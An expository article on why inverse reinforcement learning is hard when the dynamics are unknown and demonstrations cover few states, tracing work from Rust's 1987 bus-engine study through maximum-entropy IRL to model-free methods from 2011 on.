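# Why inverse reinforcement learning struggles when the dynamics are unknown and the data cover few states

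## What inverse reinforcement learning infers, and from what data

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from records of its behaviour. The agent might be a commuter, a physician choosing treatments or a helicopter pilot. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a number measuring how good each step is, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL instead starts with the behaviour and infers the reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 2000. Economists had studied a closely related problem, dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces how the two fields arrived at nearly the same mathematics.

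We can infer an agent's goal from a choice only by comparing it with the choices the agent didn't make. This requires knowing where those other choices would have led and what the agent would have done from there, but records of behaviour contain neither. Since about 2011, researchers have tried to supply this missing information, or at least to work out how much uncertainty its absence leaves.

### The decision problem

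Nearly all of this research describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor. The dynamics P(s′|s,a) give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The reward r(s,a) is the number the agent receives for taking a in s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts about 60% as much as an immediate one.

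For a driver crossing a city, the state is the junction she has reached and the action is the turn she takes. The dynamics are mostly deterministic, since a left turn leads to the next junction on the left, but a lifting bridge can make some outcomes random. Travel time, fuel use and driving on motorways might each lower her reward.

A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. The value V(s) is the total discounted reward to expect from state s onward, and Q(s,a) is the same total when the first action is a. For an agent that always takes the best action, two recursive equations, known as Bellman equations, tie these together:

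Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), summing over next states s′

V(s) = the largest Q(s,a) among the actions a available in s

With bounded rewards, these equations have exactly one solution. Applying them repeatedly to any initial guess converges to it, because each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The Q of a single turn depends on the V of the next junction, which depends on the Q of every turn there, and so on across the map.

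An agent that always takes the best action is a poor model of a person. The same driver turns left on Monday and right on Tuesday, and under the strict model that is impossible unless the two turns tie exactly. Much modern work therefore assumes a soft-optimal expert. ("Expert" is the field's word for the agent under observation, whether or not it is any good.) A soft-optimal expert picks better actions more often without always picking the best. In the form that Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, derives, the equation for Q stays as it was, and the other equation becomes

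V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), summing over actions a

with the policy

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

Suppose two turns have Q-values of 2 and 1. Then V is about 2.31, and the driver takes the better turn 73% of the time. If the Q-values differed by 5 instead of 1, she would take the better turn more than 99% of the time.

These formulas have two interpretations. Economists suppose that the driver sees things the observer does not, such as rain or a text message from home. These add a random bonus to each action, and she takes the action that is best once the bonuses are included. Machine-learning researchers more often suppose that the agent benefits from keeping its behaviour random. Kang proves that, with the random bonuses suitably scaled, both interpretations give the same Q, the same policy and the same distribution of trajectories, so no amount of data on states and actions could distinguish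 them. Rawat and Rust doubt that the second interpretation describes people well. They also concede that the economists' interpretation relies on a restrictive assumption about the distribution of the bonuses, which is used largely because it simplifies the formulas.

### Why infer a reward at all

The learner is the algorithm that infers the reward function r from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of the expert's states and actions. The demonstrations don't include rewards, and several reward functions can fit the same behaviour equally well, so inferring r is difficult even with perfect data.

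If the aim is only to imitate the expert, behavioural cloning is a simpler method. It treats the demonstrations as labelled examples, with the state as input and the action as label, and fits the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest log-probability. This is supervised learning and needs neither the dynamics nor a reward. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that it usually fails because small errors accumulate. The learned policy strays into states the expert rarely or never visited, where it has few or no examples, and then strays further. One remedy is to ask the expert for the right action in the states the policy reached, but this requires the expert to still be available.

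Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A clone that has learned to turn right at a particular junction has not learned what to do at junctions the expert never visited, but a robot that has inferred a preference for fast roads with few stop signs can apply it anywhere. This works because the robot has a map and a record of the speed limits and stop signs for the whole city, so the example slightly favors IRL.

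Still, a reward has uses that a copied policy lacks, such as explaining behavior. A health economist who infers a reward from physicians' decisions gets an estimate of how they trade risk against benefit, which a policy that only reproduces their prescriptions would leave implicit.

Inferred preferences can also be used to predict behaviour after the environment changes. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily and has varied the tax too little for anyone to learn its effects from past changes. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed how people with the same preferences would behave under other taxes. They found that cutting the tax on new cars while raising the tax on petrol could leave most Danes better off, bring in more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. A model that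 only copied current behaviour could not make this forecast, though the forecast is only as good as the inferred preferences.

Researchers can also use a reward to train an agent whose body or abilities differ from the expert's, and for which the expert's actions might be wrong. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is roughly of this kind. Google researchers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and used it to recommend routes, improving route quality by 16 to 24%. Routing is a favourable case because the dynamics are given by a road map that Google already owns.

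### Three gaps in the data

A city with 1,000 junctions and three possible turns at each has 3,000 state-action pairs. Suppose a driver has recorded 200 trips, which together pass through 40 of the junctions and use 52 of the 120 possible turns there.

The 960 junctions she never passed are *unseen states*. The data don't show where the turns there lead or which one she would choose. The 68 turns she never took at familiar junctions are *untried actions*. The data show that she preferred something else, but not what she was avoiding. Even the 52 turns she did take suffer from *too few repetitions*. Say she has driven towards the lifting bridge five times and found it open to cars each time. If boats close the road one time in five, she would still get five clear crossings in a row about a third of the time, so her trips barely distinguish that bridge from one that never lifts. Similarly,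 three left turns on three visits do not establish that she always turns left.

More trips by the same driver reliably close only the last of these gaps, and only for turns she keeps making. The error in an estimated probability falls with the square root of the number of observations, so after 500 crossings she would know the bridge's one-in-five chance to within about two percentage points.

Whether more data would reveal unseen states and untried actions depends on the support of her policy, the set of states or state-action pairs that it reaches with positive probability. Suppose she visits a garden centre on one trip in a hundred. There is about a 13% chance that her 200 trips all miss it, but less than a 1% chance that 500 trips would. If the junction there is missing only by bad luck, more data will eventually include it. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) point out in *Offline Inverse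 RL* that pairs outside the support of the policy that collected the data never appear, even in the limit of infinite samples. If she always drives the same few routes, a million more trips will add no data about the rest of the city.

In practice, soft-optimality does little to help the data cover more junctions. The formula gives every action some positive probability, so every junction she could drive to lies within her support and would eventually appear in the data, given enough trips. But a turn whose Q-value is 10 below the best has a probability of at most exp(−10), or about one in 22,000. If she passes the junction 500 times a year, she would take that turn at most about once in 44 years. For a junction behind two such turns, the chance that she reaches it on any one trip is below one in 400 million.

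Unlike support, which is yes-or-no, coverage is a matter of degree. It describes how well the distribution of the data over states and actions includes the ones an inference needs. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) measure it by dividing how often the policy of interest would visit each state-action pair by how often that pair occurs in the data, then taking the largest ratio. If a policy would spend 10% of its time on a turn that makes up 1% of the data, the ratio is at least 10. Under their basic error bound, a ratio of 10 requires ten times as much data as a ratio of 1 to reach the same accuracy. If the policy would visit a pair that never occurs in the data, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

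In ordinary reinforcement learning from fixed data, the data often need to cover only one good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs broader coverage because it has to compare the expert's actions with the alternatives. The relevant policies therefore include ones the expert rejected, which the expert's own data cover worst.

### What else the learner may have

How much these gaps hurt depends on what the learner has besides the demonstrations. In the easiest setting, it knows the dynamics, as with a road map or the rules of a board game. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that the dynamics are also known in text generation, because the state is the text so far, the action is the next word or word fragment, and the next state is the text with that piece added.

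A simulator produces a next state on request without revealing the transition probabilities. Lazzati and colleagues distinguish two kinds. With a generative model, the learner can sample the result of any action in any state. With a forward model, it has to begin at a starting state and reach other states by taking actions. Access to the real environment works like a forward model, except that mistakes there have consequences.

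In the remaining two settings the learner works offline, from a fixed dataset, with no further access to the environment or the expert. In one, it has the demonstrations and behavioural data, which are trajectories from a policy other than the expert's. For the driver, these could be location traces from the city's taxis, which show where many turns lead but not what she prefers. In the other, it has only the demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar observe that IRL methods commonly assume enough access to the dynamics to run unlimited trials, and Lazzati and colleagues object that most applications are much more like the offline settings.

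| What the learner has | Where untried actions lead | Where actions lead in unseen states | Too few repetitions to estimate the dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known dynamics | Known | Known | Not a problem |
| Simulator | Found by sampling | Found by sampling, in any state the simulator can reach | Solved by more runs |
| Demonstrations and behavioural data | Known only where the other policy tried them | Known only where the other policy went | Eased where the other policy repeats a pair |
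| Demonstrations alone | Unknown | Unknown | Remains |

The table concerns only the dynamics. None of the four settings adds observations of the driver, so all of them lack her choices at the 960 unseen junctions. This matters less when the dynamics are known, because the learner can take any candidate reward that assigns a number to every turn in the city, solve the Bellman equations for V everywhere, and compute the turns a soft-optimal driver would make at the unseen junctions. Without the dynamics, the learner cannot do that calculation.

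## Why a reward depends on transitions and states nobody observed (1987 to 2010)

The first researchers to infer rewards from sequences of choices mostly assumed the dynamics were known, or found them easy to estimate. Their methods still show what the dynamics are needed for, because each method has a step that requires them.

### Transitions first, payoffs second

Harold Zurcher ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month he decided, for every bus, whether to keep its engine or install a rebuilt one. A replacement cost about $8,000, while an old engine cost more to run and might break down with passengers aboard. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, used ten years of odometer readings and maintenance records to work out how Zurcher weighed these costs. Operations researchers usually derived the best replacement schedule from known costs, and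 Rust called his task the "inverse" problem. Ng and Russell's paper on inverse reinforcement learning appeared thirteen years later.

The state is the mileage on the current engine, which Rust divided into 90 intervals of 5,000 miles. The actions are keep and replace, and the reward is minus the cost. Rust first estimated the dynamics from how far the buses travelled each month. In his main sample of 104 buses, a bus stayed in its interval in 35% of months, moved up one interval in 64% and moved up two in about 1%. A replacement resets the mileage to zero, after which the same three probabilities apply.

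After estimating the dynamics, Rust searched for the costs. For each candidate pair of a replacement cost and a rate at which running costs rise with mileage, a computer solved the Bellman equations and calculated how probable Zurcher's actual decisions would be if he were soft-optimal. Rust kept the pair that made those decisions most probable. He then re-estimated the dynamics and the costs together, and the estimates hardly changed.

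Rust's model of how mileage accumulates supplied much that the records lacked. Its table of transition probabilities has 180 rows, one for each action in each of the 90 mileage intervals, and the records could not have filled each row separately. Only 60 of the 8,156 monthly observations led to a replacement, and none of those came before 121,300 miles, so the records contain no replacements in the first 24 intervals. They also contain none in the last dozen, which lie beyond the highest mileage at which Zurcher replaced an engine. Rust filled all 180 rows with two free parameters by assuming that a rebuilt engine is as good as new and that monthly mileage follows the same distribution however worn the engine is.

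For buses, these assumptions are reasonable. Zurcher told Rust that rebuilt engines were at least as good as new ones. The assumption about mileage had weaker support because, in the raw data, a bus that travelled far in one month tended to travel far in the next, which the model rules out. Rust kept the assumption because the pattern was no longer significant once he grouped the mileages into intervals.

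The inferred costs also depended heavily on how much weight Rust assumed Zurcher gave to the future. Rust fitted the same records with a monthly discount factor of 0.9999, which makes Zurcher very far-sighted, and with a factor of 0, which makes him consider only the current month. With a factor of 0, running costs had to rise with mileage about 27 times as steeply to explain the same replacements. This is because a manager who ignores the future replaces an engine only if this month's extra running cost exceeds the price of the replacement, while a far-sighted one also counts the years of slightly higher costs he would avoid.

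The far-sighted version fitted better, by 6.4 points of log-likelihood, when Rust assumed that costs rise linearly with mileage. When he allowed a cubic curve, the two versions were within about 0.1 of each other. When he allowed the cost to be any function of mileage, they fitted equally well to three decimal places. The evidence that Zurcher was far-sighted therefore depended on the assumption of linear costs. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All*, later replicated Rust's twelve main estimates and six tests of short-sightedness, so an error in the original computation is unlikely to explain this pattern.

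### Why payoffs need a normalisation

Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller had the main ingredient of an explanation in 1993. For a soft-optimal expert, the choice probabilities in a state fix the differences between its Q-values:

log π(a|s) − log π(a′|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)

Economists could use this to estimate payoffs without solving the decision problem again for every candidate set of payoffs, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes. But each Q-value combines an immediate payoff with the value of everything that follows, and the choices alone aren't enough to separate the two.

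*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) showed that even an analyst who knows the dynamics must fix the distribution of the random bonuses, the discount factor, and the current and future payoffs of one reference action. Exactly one set of payoffs for the other actions then fits the choices, but if she fixes these things differently, a different set fits just as well. In particular, Magnac and Thesmar credit Charles Manski with the result that a discount factor of 0 can fit any choices if the payoffs are free to adjust, which is why Rust's two versions tied.

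The city of 1,000 junctions with three turns at each has 3,000 unknown rewards. The three choice probabilities at each junction sum to 1, so only two of them are free. Even a complete record of the driver's behaviour would therefore supply only 2,000 numbers, one too few at each junction. Economists commonly supply the missing number with an anchor action, which is one action in each state whose reward they know or assume. Rawat and Rust describe a recent case in which the anchor is fairly natural. In a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction, Peter Lee and colleagues set the payoff of giving up on the story to zero.

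A model with the wrong anchor payoff still fits the observed choices perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence that the anchor is right. In *Identifying the discount factor*, Abbring and Daljord (2020) note that Magnac and Thesmar's result implies that choice data cannot falsify these models without further restrictions. They propose finding two situations that have the same immediate payoff but lead to different futures. If the expert chooses differently in the two, the difference in futures must be the reason. This approach requires the analyst to know where the actions lead.

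Magnac and Thesmar also noticed that an agent who always takes the best action never learns where the other actions lead, and neither does an observer. They avoid this problem with the random bonuses, which make people in the same state act differently, so each person can learn from what happens to the others. This is plausible for thousands of workers choosing among jobs, but one driver with 200 recorded trips may have nobody else to learn from.

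### A condition that uses every row

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) made the stricter assumption that the expert always takes the best action. They asked which rewards would make a given policy optimal.

The answer takes a few lines of algebra, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out for students. Suppose that the reward depends only on the state, and list the rewards in a vector R. Let P_expert be the matrix whose row for state s gives the probabilities of the next state when the expert acts there, and let P_a be the same matrix for some other action a. The expert's values satisfy V = R + γP_expert V, and therefore

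V = (I − γP_expert)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because each row of P_expert sums to 1 and γ is below 1. In any given state, the immediate reward is the same whatever the expert does, so the expert's action is at least as good as a if it leads to states that are worth at least as much on average. This means that P_expert V ≥ P_a V in every state. Substituting for V gives

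(P_expert − P_a)(I − γP_expert)⁻¹R ≥ 0

for every alternative a. A reward explains the expert's behaviour exactly when it satisfies all of these inequalities.

The inverse equals the sum I + γP_expert + γ²P_expert² + …, which adds up the expert's expected visits to each state, discounted by how far in the future they occur. To check that the driver was right not to turn down an alley, we need to know where the alley leads, which requires a row of P_a. We also need to know what she would do at its far end and at the junction after that, which requires rows of P_expert for places she may never have been. Across the city, the condition uses all 3,000 rows of the dynamics, but the driver's trips provide data on 52 of them.

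Two of the three algorithms that Ng and Russell proposed assume that the learner knows the entire policy, and the third uses a finite set of recorded trajectories. Ng and Russell concentrated on the problem that far too many rewards satisfy the condition, rather than on missing rows. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the condition, because it makes every policy optimal. They suggested using linear programming to find the reward that makes the observed policy outperform its alternatives by the largest margin. This rules out the zero reward, but it is a rule of thumb, and the data do not favour the chosen reward over the others.

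### Planning everywhere at every step

One way to handle this ambiguity is to stop trying to recover the true reward. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as time on motorways and number of turns. Two policies with the same expected discounted total of every feature earn the same total reward, whatever the weights. A learner that matches the expert's feature totals therefore performs as well as the expert, even if it never finds the expert's weights.

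But many policies can match the same feature totals. To choose among them, Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed maximum-entropy IRL in 2008, which selects the most random behaviour consistent with the expert's totals. They reasoned that anything less random would assume something the data don't support. They tested the method on the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and Rawat and Rust report that it was nearly 80% accurate on held-out routes.

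The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights and improves it in repeated rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. A backward pass solves the soft Bellman equations for the current weights, giving a value and a policy in every state.
2. A forward pass follows that policy from the starting states and computes how much of each feature it would accumulate.
3. An update raises the weight of any feature that the expert accumulated more of than the policy did, and lowers the weight of any feature it accumulated less of.

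The rounds stop when the totals match.

The backward pass has to cover places the expert never went because the policy under test might go there. Suppose the current weights give fast roads a high reward, and the forward pass sends a fifth of all trips onto a ring road our driver never used. Her total for ring-road miles is zero, so the update lowers the weight on the features that drew trips there. The algorithm can learn about her preferences from a road she avoided only because its dynamics model includes that road, how to reach it and where it goes. If the model had left the ring road out, the algorithm would have learned nothing about fast roads from the same trips.

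Ziebart and colleagues' first version had a flaw when outcomes are random. It measured the randomness of whole trajectories, which comes from the environment as well as the expert's choices. In its usual form, the method weights each trajectory by its probability under the dynamics times the exponential of its total reward. If an action leads with equal chance to a state worth 10 or one worth −10, its average value is 0, but this weighting values it at log(½e¹⁰ + ½e⁻¹⁰), or about 9.3. The model expert therefore behaves almost as though it could choose the better outcome.

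In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues corrected this with maximum causal entropy IRL, which counts only the randomness in the expert's actions, given what has happened so far. Rawat and Rust show that the resulting policy satisfies the same soft Bellman equations as Rust's model of Zurcher. Choosing the weights by causal entropy is also equivalent to maximizing the probability of the observed actions, as Rust did in 1987. The two versions of the entropy method agree when the dynamics are deterministic, as in an ordinary road network.

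### Solving for the reward

The shared equations also allow us to work directly from behaviour back to the reward. For a soft-optimal expert, log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Replacing Q(s,a) with r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), summing over next states s′.

The first term measures how likely the expert is to take the action. The other two correct for future rewards. The expert may take an action only because it leads to a valuable state, so we have to subtract that state's value before attributing the rest to the immediate reward.

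Demonstrations never contain V, so the learner has to work it out. An anchor action a₀ with a known reward makes this possible, because the same formula applied to a₀ can be solved for V:

V(s) = r(s,a₀) − log π(a₀|s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a₀) V(s′)

Each state has one such equation. Together these equations determine V everywhere, provided the learner knows where the anchor action leads from each state and how often the expert would choose it there.

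For an untried action in a visited state, the data do not determine two terms of the reward formula. The sum over next states is unknown because nobody has seen where the action leads, and the data put only an upper limit on log π(a|s). If the driver has passed a junction 50 times without turning right, the probability that she turns right there is probably below 6%. It could be 5% or one in a billion, so the logarithm could be about −3 or about −21.

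When an action leads to an unseen next state s′, the learner cannot compute V(s′), because the anchor equation for s′ needs the expert's choices there. This is true even if the learner knows log π(a|s) well and has P(s′|s,a) from a map. V(s) can also be unknown if the anchor action in s leads towards unseen states. The reward at a familiar junction can therefore be uncertain because data are missing several junctions away.

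A small example shows how much this can matter. Let γ be 0.9, and let the expert choose between left and right at a junction A. A camera at A shows that the expert goes left 88% of the time, but it records nothing after the turn. Left ends the episode, with value 0. Right leads with probability p to an unseen state B, and otherwise also ends the episode with value 0. When we subtract the formula for right from the formula for left, V(A) cancels and leaves

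r(A,left) − r(A,right) = log(0.88/0.12) + 0.9 p V(B) = 1.99 + 0.9 p V(B)

| Chance that right leads to B | V(B) = −10 | V(B) = 0 | V(B) = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| p = 0.5 | −2.51 | 1.99 | 6.49 |
| p = 1 | −7.01 | 1.99 | 10.99 |

The expert's behaviour is the same in all nine cells. If B is good, the expert gives it up by going left, so left must have a large immediate reward. If B is bad, the expert still risks it 12% of the time, so the immediate reward for going right must make up for that risk. At p = 0.5 and V(B) = −10, the inferred immediate reward is higher for going right, even though the expert usually goes left. This reversal occurs whenever p V(B) falls below about −2.2.

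Recording what happens after each turn would help, but only for turns the expert makes, so p would remain unknown if the expert never turned right. If the camera had followed 12 right turns and none had reached B, we could be 95% confident that p was below about 0.22. With V(B) anywhere between −10 and 10, the reward gap would lie between roughly 0 and 4. After 1,200 right turns without a visit to B, the gap would be within about 0.02 of 1.99.

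### What perfect data would leave open

Even if the learner knows p and has watched the expert at B for years, it can't determine the reward gap at A. V(B) depends on the rewards at B, which the learner is also trying to infer. Without an anchor, it can offset a change in those rewards with a change in the reward gap at A and explain the expert's choices equally well.

This freedom has a precise form, known as potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described in 1999. Choose any number h(s) for each state, called its potential, and define a new reward

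r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s)

On average, r_h adds the discounted potential of each state when the agent moves there and subtracts it on the next move. Over a whole trajectory these terms cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which no action can change. The two rewards r and r_h therefore have the same optimal policy and the same soft-optimal policy. In the example with p = 0.5, setting h(B) = 10 and every other potential to 0 adds 4.5 to the reward for turning right and subtracts 10 from every reward at B. Nobody could tell the two rewards apart by observing the expert in this environment.

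One member of this family, r(s,a) = log π(a|s), makes V equal to 0 everywhere and fits any soft-optimal behaviour perfectly. It needs no dynamics or discount factor, but it is uninformative because it only restates the policy as a reward. The zero reward is similarly uninformative for Ng and Russell's strictly optimal expert, since it fits every policy. For a soft-optimal expert, the zero reward fits only the policy that keeps its choices as random as possible over the whole discounted future. In 2021, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch characterised the full set of rewards that could produce a given soft-optimal policy in a given environment. They also showed that observing the same expert under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant.

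Whether shaping does harm depends on what the reward is for. All the rewards in the family predict the same behaviour under the current dynamics. They also predict the same response to a toll on right turns, since adding a known payment to each of them leaves them differing only by a potential. Their predictions differ once the dynamics change. Suppose that p = 0.5 and V(B) = 10, so the true reward gap is 6.49. If roadworks then cut B off, the expert goes left 99.8% of the time. The reward log π gives a gap of only 1.99 and predicts that the expert will keep going left 88% of the time.

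A correct anchor removes this ambiguity if we know how the expert behaves at B. Suppose B has an exit that is worth 0 and ends the episode. If the expert takes it with probability q, the anchor equation gives V(B) = −log q. V(B) would be 0.69 if the expert took the exit half the time, and 10 if it took the exit about once in 22,000 visits. If nobody has observed the expert at B, q is unknown, and the anchor tells us only that V(B) is not negative. In the example, this rules out a reversal of the preference, but with p also unknown, the gap could be anything from 1.99 upwards.

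The uncertainty from missing data is also more dangerous than shaping, because it can produce wrong predictions even when the environment hasn't changed. Suppose the learner guesses p = 0 and infers a gap of 1.99, when in fact right leads to B half the time. If it later gets an accurate map and correctly values B at 10, it will calculate that right is better than left by about 2.5 and predict that the expert goes left about 8% of the time, while the camera at A still records 88%. Later researchers proved how large such errors can get when the data are fixed.

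### One problem in two fields

Rawat and Rust find that the two fields still differ in practice, though they share the same mathematics. Economists mainly want to forecast what people will do after a policy changes, so they pay close attention to normalisations. IRL researchers mainly want to train agents, and have more often used a principle such as the largest margin or the greatest entropy to choose one reward from those that fit. This is often good enough for an agent that will act in the same environment as the expert. But Rawat and Rust warn that a self-driving car trained on a reward inferred from city traffic may do badly in the countryside, where other traffic follows different dynamics.

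Both fields also usually assume that the expert knows the true dynamics, which economists call rational expectations. But the P in the reward formula is the dynamics as the expert believes them to be. If the expert at A believes that right leads to a valuable B half the time, when it never does, a learner using the true dynamics will infer a gap of 1.99 where the true gap is 6.49. Later methods that estimate the reward and the dynamics together can relax this assumption. Other methods use classification and regression to avoid modeling the dynamics explicitly, but Rawat and Rust point out that these still assume rational expectations and need enough recorded transitions.

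Several of the best-known successes of inverse reinforcement learning came from problems where there was little doubt about the dynamics. Rawat and Rust think a study of taxi trajectories in Shanghai worked because roads have deterministic transitions and the researchers only wanted to match the observed trips. They regard building an accurate model of an environment from limited data as a deep, unresolved problem.

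## Methods that avoid a model of the dynamics (from 2011)

An accurate model of the dynamics is hard to build from limited data. From 2011, researchers found several ways to infer a reward without transition probabilities. Each method needs something in their place, which usually includes a record of what happens when someone takes actions the expert avoids.

### Reweighting other trajectories

Maximum-entropy IRL uses the dynamics to compute how much of each feature its current policy would accumulate. *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) instead estimates these totals from additional trajectories. These can come from a poor policy, even one that acts at random, as long as its behavior is varied enough.

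The method looks for a distribution over trajectories that matches the expert's feature totals to within a small tolerance, and otherwise stays as close as possible to the behaviour of some baseline policy. The solution gives each trajectory τ a probability proportional to

D(τ) U(τ) exp(θ·f(τ))

Here D(τ) is the probability of the trajectory's state transitions, U(τ) is the probability that the baseline policy would choose its actions, f(τ) lists its feature totals, and θ holds the reward weights. D(τ) is unknown without the dynamics. But if a policy π generated the trajectory, it did so with probability D(τ)π(τ), where π(τ) is the probability of its actions under π. Importance sampling corrects for the source of the trajectories by dividing the probability we want by the probability that produced them, and D(τ) cancels:

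weight(τ) = U(τ)/π(τ) × exp(θ·f(τ))

The next states in the sample already occur with the right frequencies, so the learner never has to work out what those frequencies are.

Suppose the learner has ten taxi trips, one of which uses the ring road, and takes the taxis' own policy as the baseline, so that U(τ)/π(τ) is 1. If the current reward weight on using the ring road is 2 and the trips are otherwise alike, that trip counts e², or 7.4, and the other nine count 1 each. The estimated share of trips on the ring road is 7.4/16.4, or 45%. Our driver never uses it, so the update lowers the weight. If none of the ten taxis had used the ring road, the estimated share would be zero, the same as hers, and the update would leave the weight at 2, so the taxi trips need to include roads the driver avoids.

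Because the formula weights whole trajectories, it also favours lucky ones when outcomes are random, as does Ziebart and colleagues' first version of maximum-entropy IRL. The 2010 version corrects this, but the dynamics do not cancel in it, because its policy depends on soft values, which depend on the dynamics.

Boularias and colleagues tested relative entropy IRL with ten demonstrations in a 50-by-50 gridworld where moves fail 30% of the time. Maximum-entropy IRL with an estimated transition matrix missed the high reward at the goal because its model was inaccurate. Relative entropy IRL found a reward similar to the expert's using ten random trajectories. In a racing simulation with 5,100 states, both methods did almost as well as the expert, but there the model-based method was given the possible next states and had to estimate only how often an action succeeds. Both tests used the true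 dynamics to find the best policy for each inferred reward. This is a fair way to compare rewards, but a user without a model would still need a way to find a policy.

### Turning the problem into classification

Edouard Klein and colleagues wanted to work from the expert's data alone. Klein's doctoral thesis describes a pendulum-balancing test that shows why earlier methods needed so much other data. The test used 100 samples from the expert and up to 3,000 more from a random policy. Replacing the estimated feature totals with nearly exact ones from a simulator made no visible difference, so the extra samples were needed mainly to find the best policy for each candidate reward. A method that skipped this step might need fewer samples.

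*Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* (Klein, Geist and colleagues, 2012) avoids a model of the dynamics by training a classifier. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of state features, with weights θ, and let F(s,a) be the expected discounted sum of those features after taking action a in state s and then behaving like the expert. The value of that action is then θ·F(s,a). The classifier uses this value to score actions and is trained to give the expert's action the top score in each recorded state. Its weights are therefore also reward weights.

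For the expert's own action, the learner can estimate F by adding up the features along the rest of the recorded trajectory. For an untried action, it needs the dynamics, a simulator, or transitions in which somebody tried that action. When none of these is available, Klein and colleagues suggest a heuristic that assumes any other action only delays the expert by one step. F for that action is then γ times F for the expert's action in the same state.

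The heuristic gives every alternative action the same score, so it treats turning into a dead end and turning onto a motorway as the same mistake. In the simplest version, the training problem doesn't depend on which action the expert took. The gap between the expert's score and any other is always (1 − γ)θ·F, where the learner estimates F for the recorded action from the states that followed. It therefore learns to reward states like the ones the expert visited.

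This can still work well. On a simulated three-lane highway, the new method needed only about 100 recorded transitions to match Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which used the full model. A plain classifier with 400 transitions did worse than the new method with about ten. The expert was usually driving fast, on the road and clear of other cars, so rewarding the states it visited was a good guess. The comparison with the classifier also favours the new method, which is scored on the optimal policy for its inferred reward. Finding that policy requires knowledge of the dynamics, which the classifier did not have.

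Klein and colleagues also prove a bound on how much any policy could improve on the expert under the inferred reward. The bound grows with the classification error, the error in F, and a coefficient that compares how often other policies could reach a state with how often the expert visits it. This coefficient is infinite if another policy can reach a state the expert never visits. The bound also requires good estimates of F for untried actions, so it does not cover the heuristic, as Klein and colleagues acknowledge.

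A successor by Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013), in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*, reverses the order. It first trains any classifier that gives each action a score q(s,a). As *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* explains, it then treats the score as a Q-value and applies the Bellman equation backwards. A recorded transition from s to s′ gives the reward estimate

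q(s,a) − γ q(s′,a′)

where a′ is the action that the classifier scores highest in s′. A regression on these estimates extends the reward to other states and actions. But a classifier's choices don't change if we add the same number to every score in a state, and doing so adds potential-based shaping to the inferred reward. The method also has no next state for an untried action. Klein and colleagues report good results from expert transitions alone on a highway simulator and on mountain car, a small benchmark about driving an underpowered car up a hill, but again with heuristics.

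### Fitting the value function directly

*Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (Tossou and Dimitrakakis, 2013) proposed two methods that assume the expert is soft-optimal. One uses consecutive state-action pairs in the demonstrations to compute a matrix that converts any reward weights into weights for the Q-function, then finds the reward weights that make the expert's choices most probable. If the expert didn't try an action in one state, the method extrapolates that action's value there from states where the expert did take it.

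The other method uses the same weights for the policy and the value function. It writes Q as a weighted sum of features and assumes that the expert picks actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where β sets how consistently the expert picks the best action. It then fits the weights to the recorded choices. The calculation uses no next states, so it is behavioural cloning with the scores labelled as Q-values. Turning those Q-values into rewards would require the transitions.

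Tossou and Dimitrakakis compared both methods with several others, all of which had access to the dynamics. The best of these was usually FIRL, a method by Sergey Levine and colleagues that constructs its own reward features. In blackjack, the method that starts from reward weights did better than all of them. In a 32-by-32 gridworld, the joint method was slightly ahead when there were few demonstrations. In tic-tac-toe, both methods learned from an optimal player's games against a random opponent. They never lost to an optimal opponent, and they beat random opponents more often than the player they had learned from. FIRL failed at this game.

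Methods without the dynamics could beat methods that had them partly because the tests measured how well the resulting policies performed, and a good clone of the expert can perform well without a correct reward. The data were also plentiful. Each gridworld episode began in a random cell and lasted eight steps, so the largest dataset, with 10,000 episodes, averaged about 78 steps for each of the 1,024 cells. In tic-tac-toe, the features for a move described the board after the move, so they already included the effect of the player's own move and left only the opponent's reply unknown.

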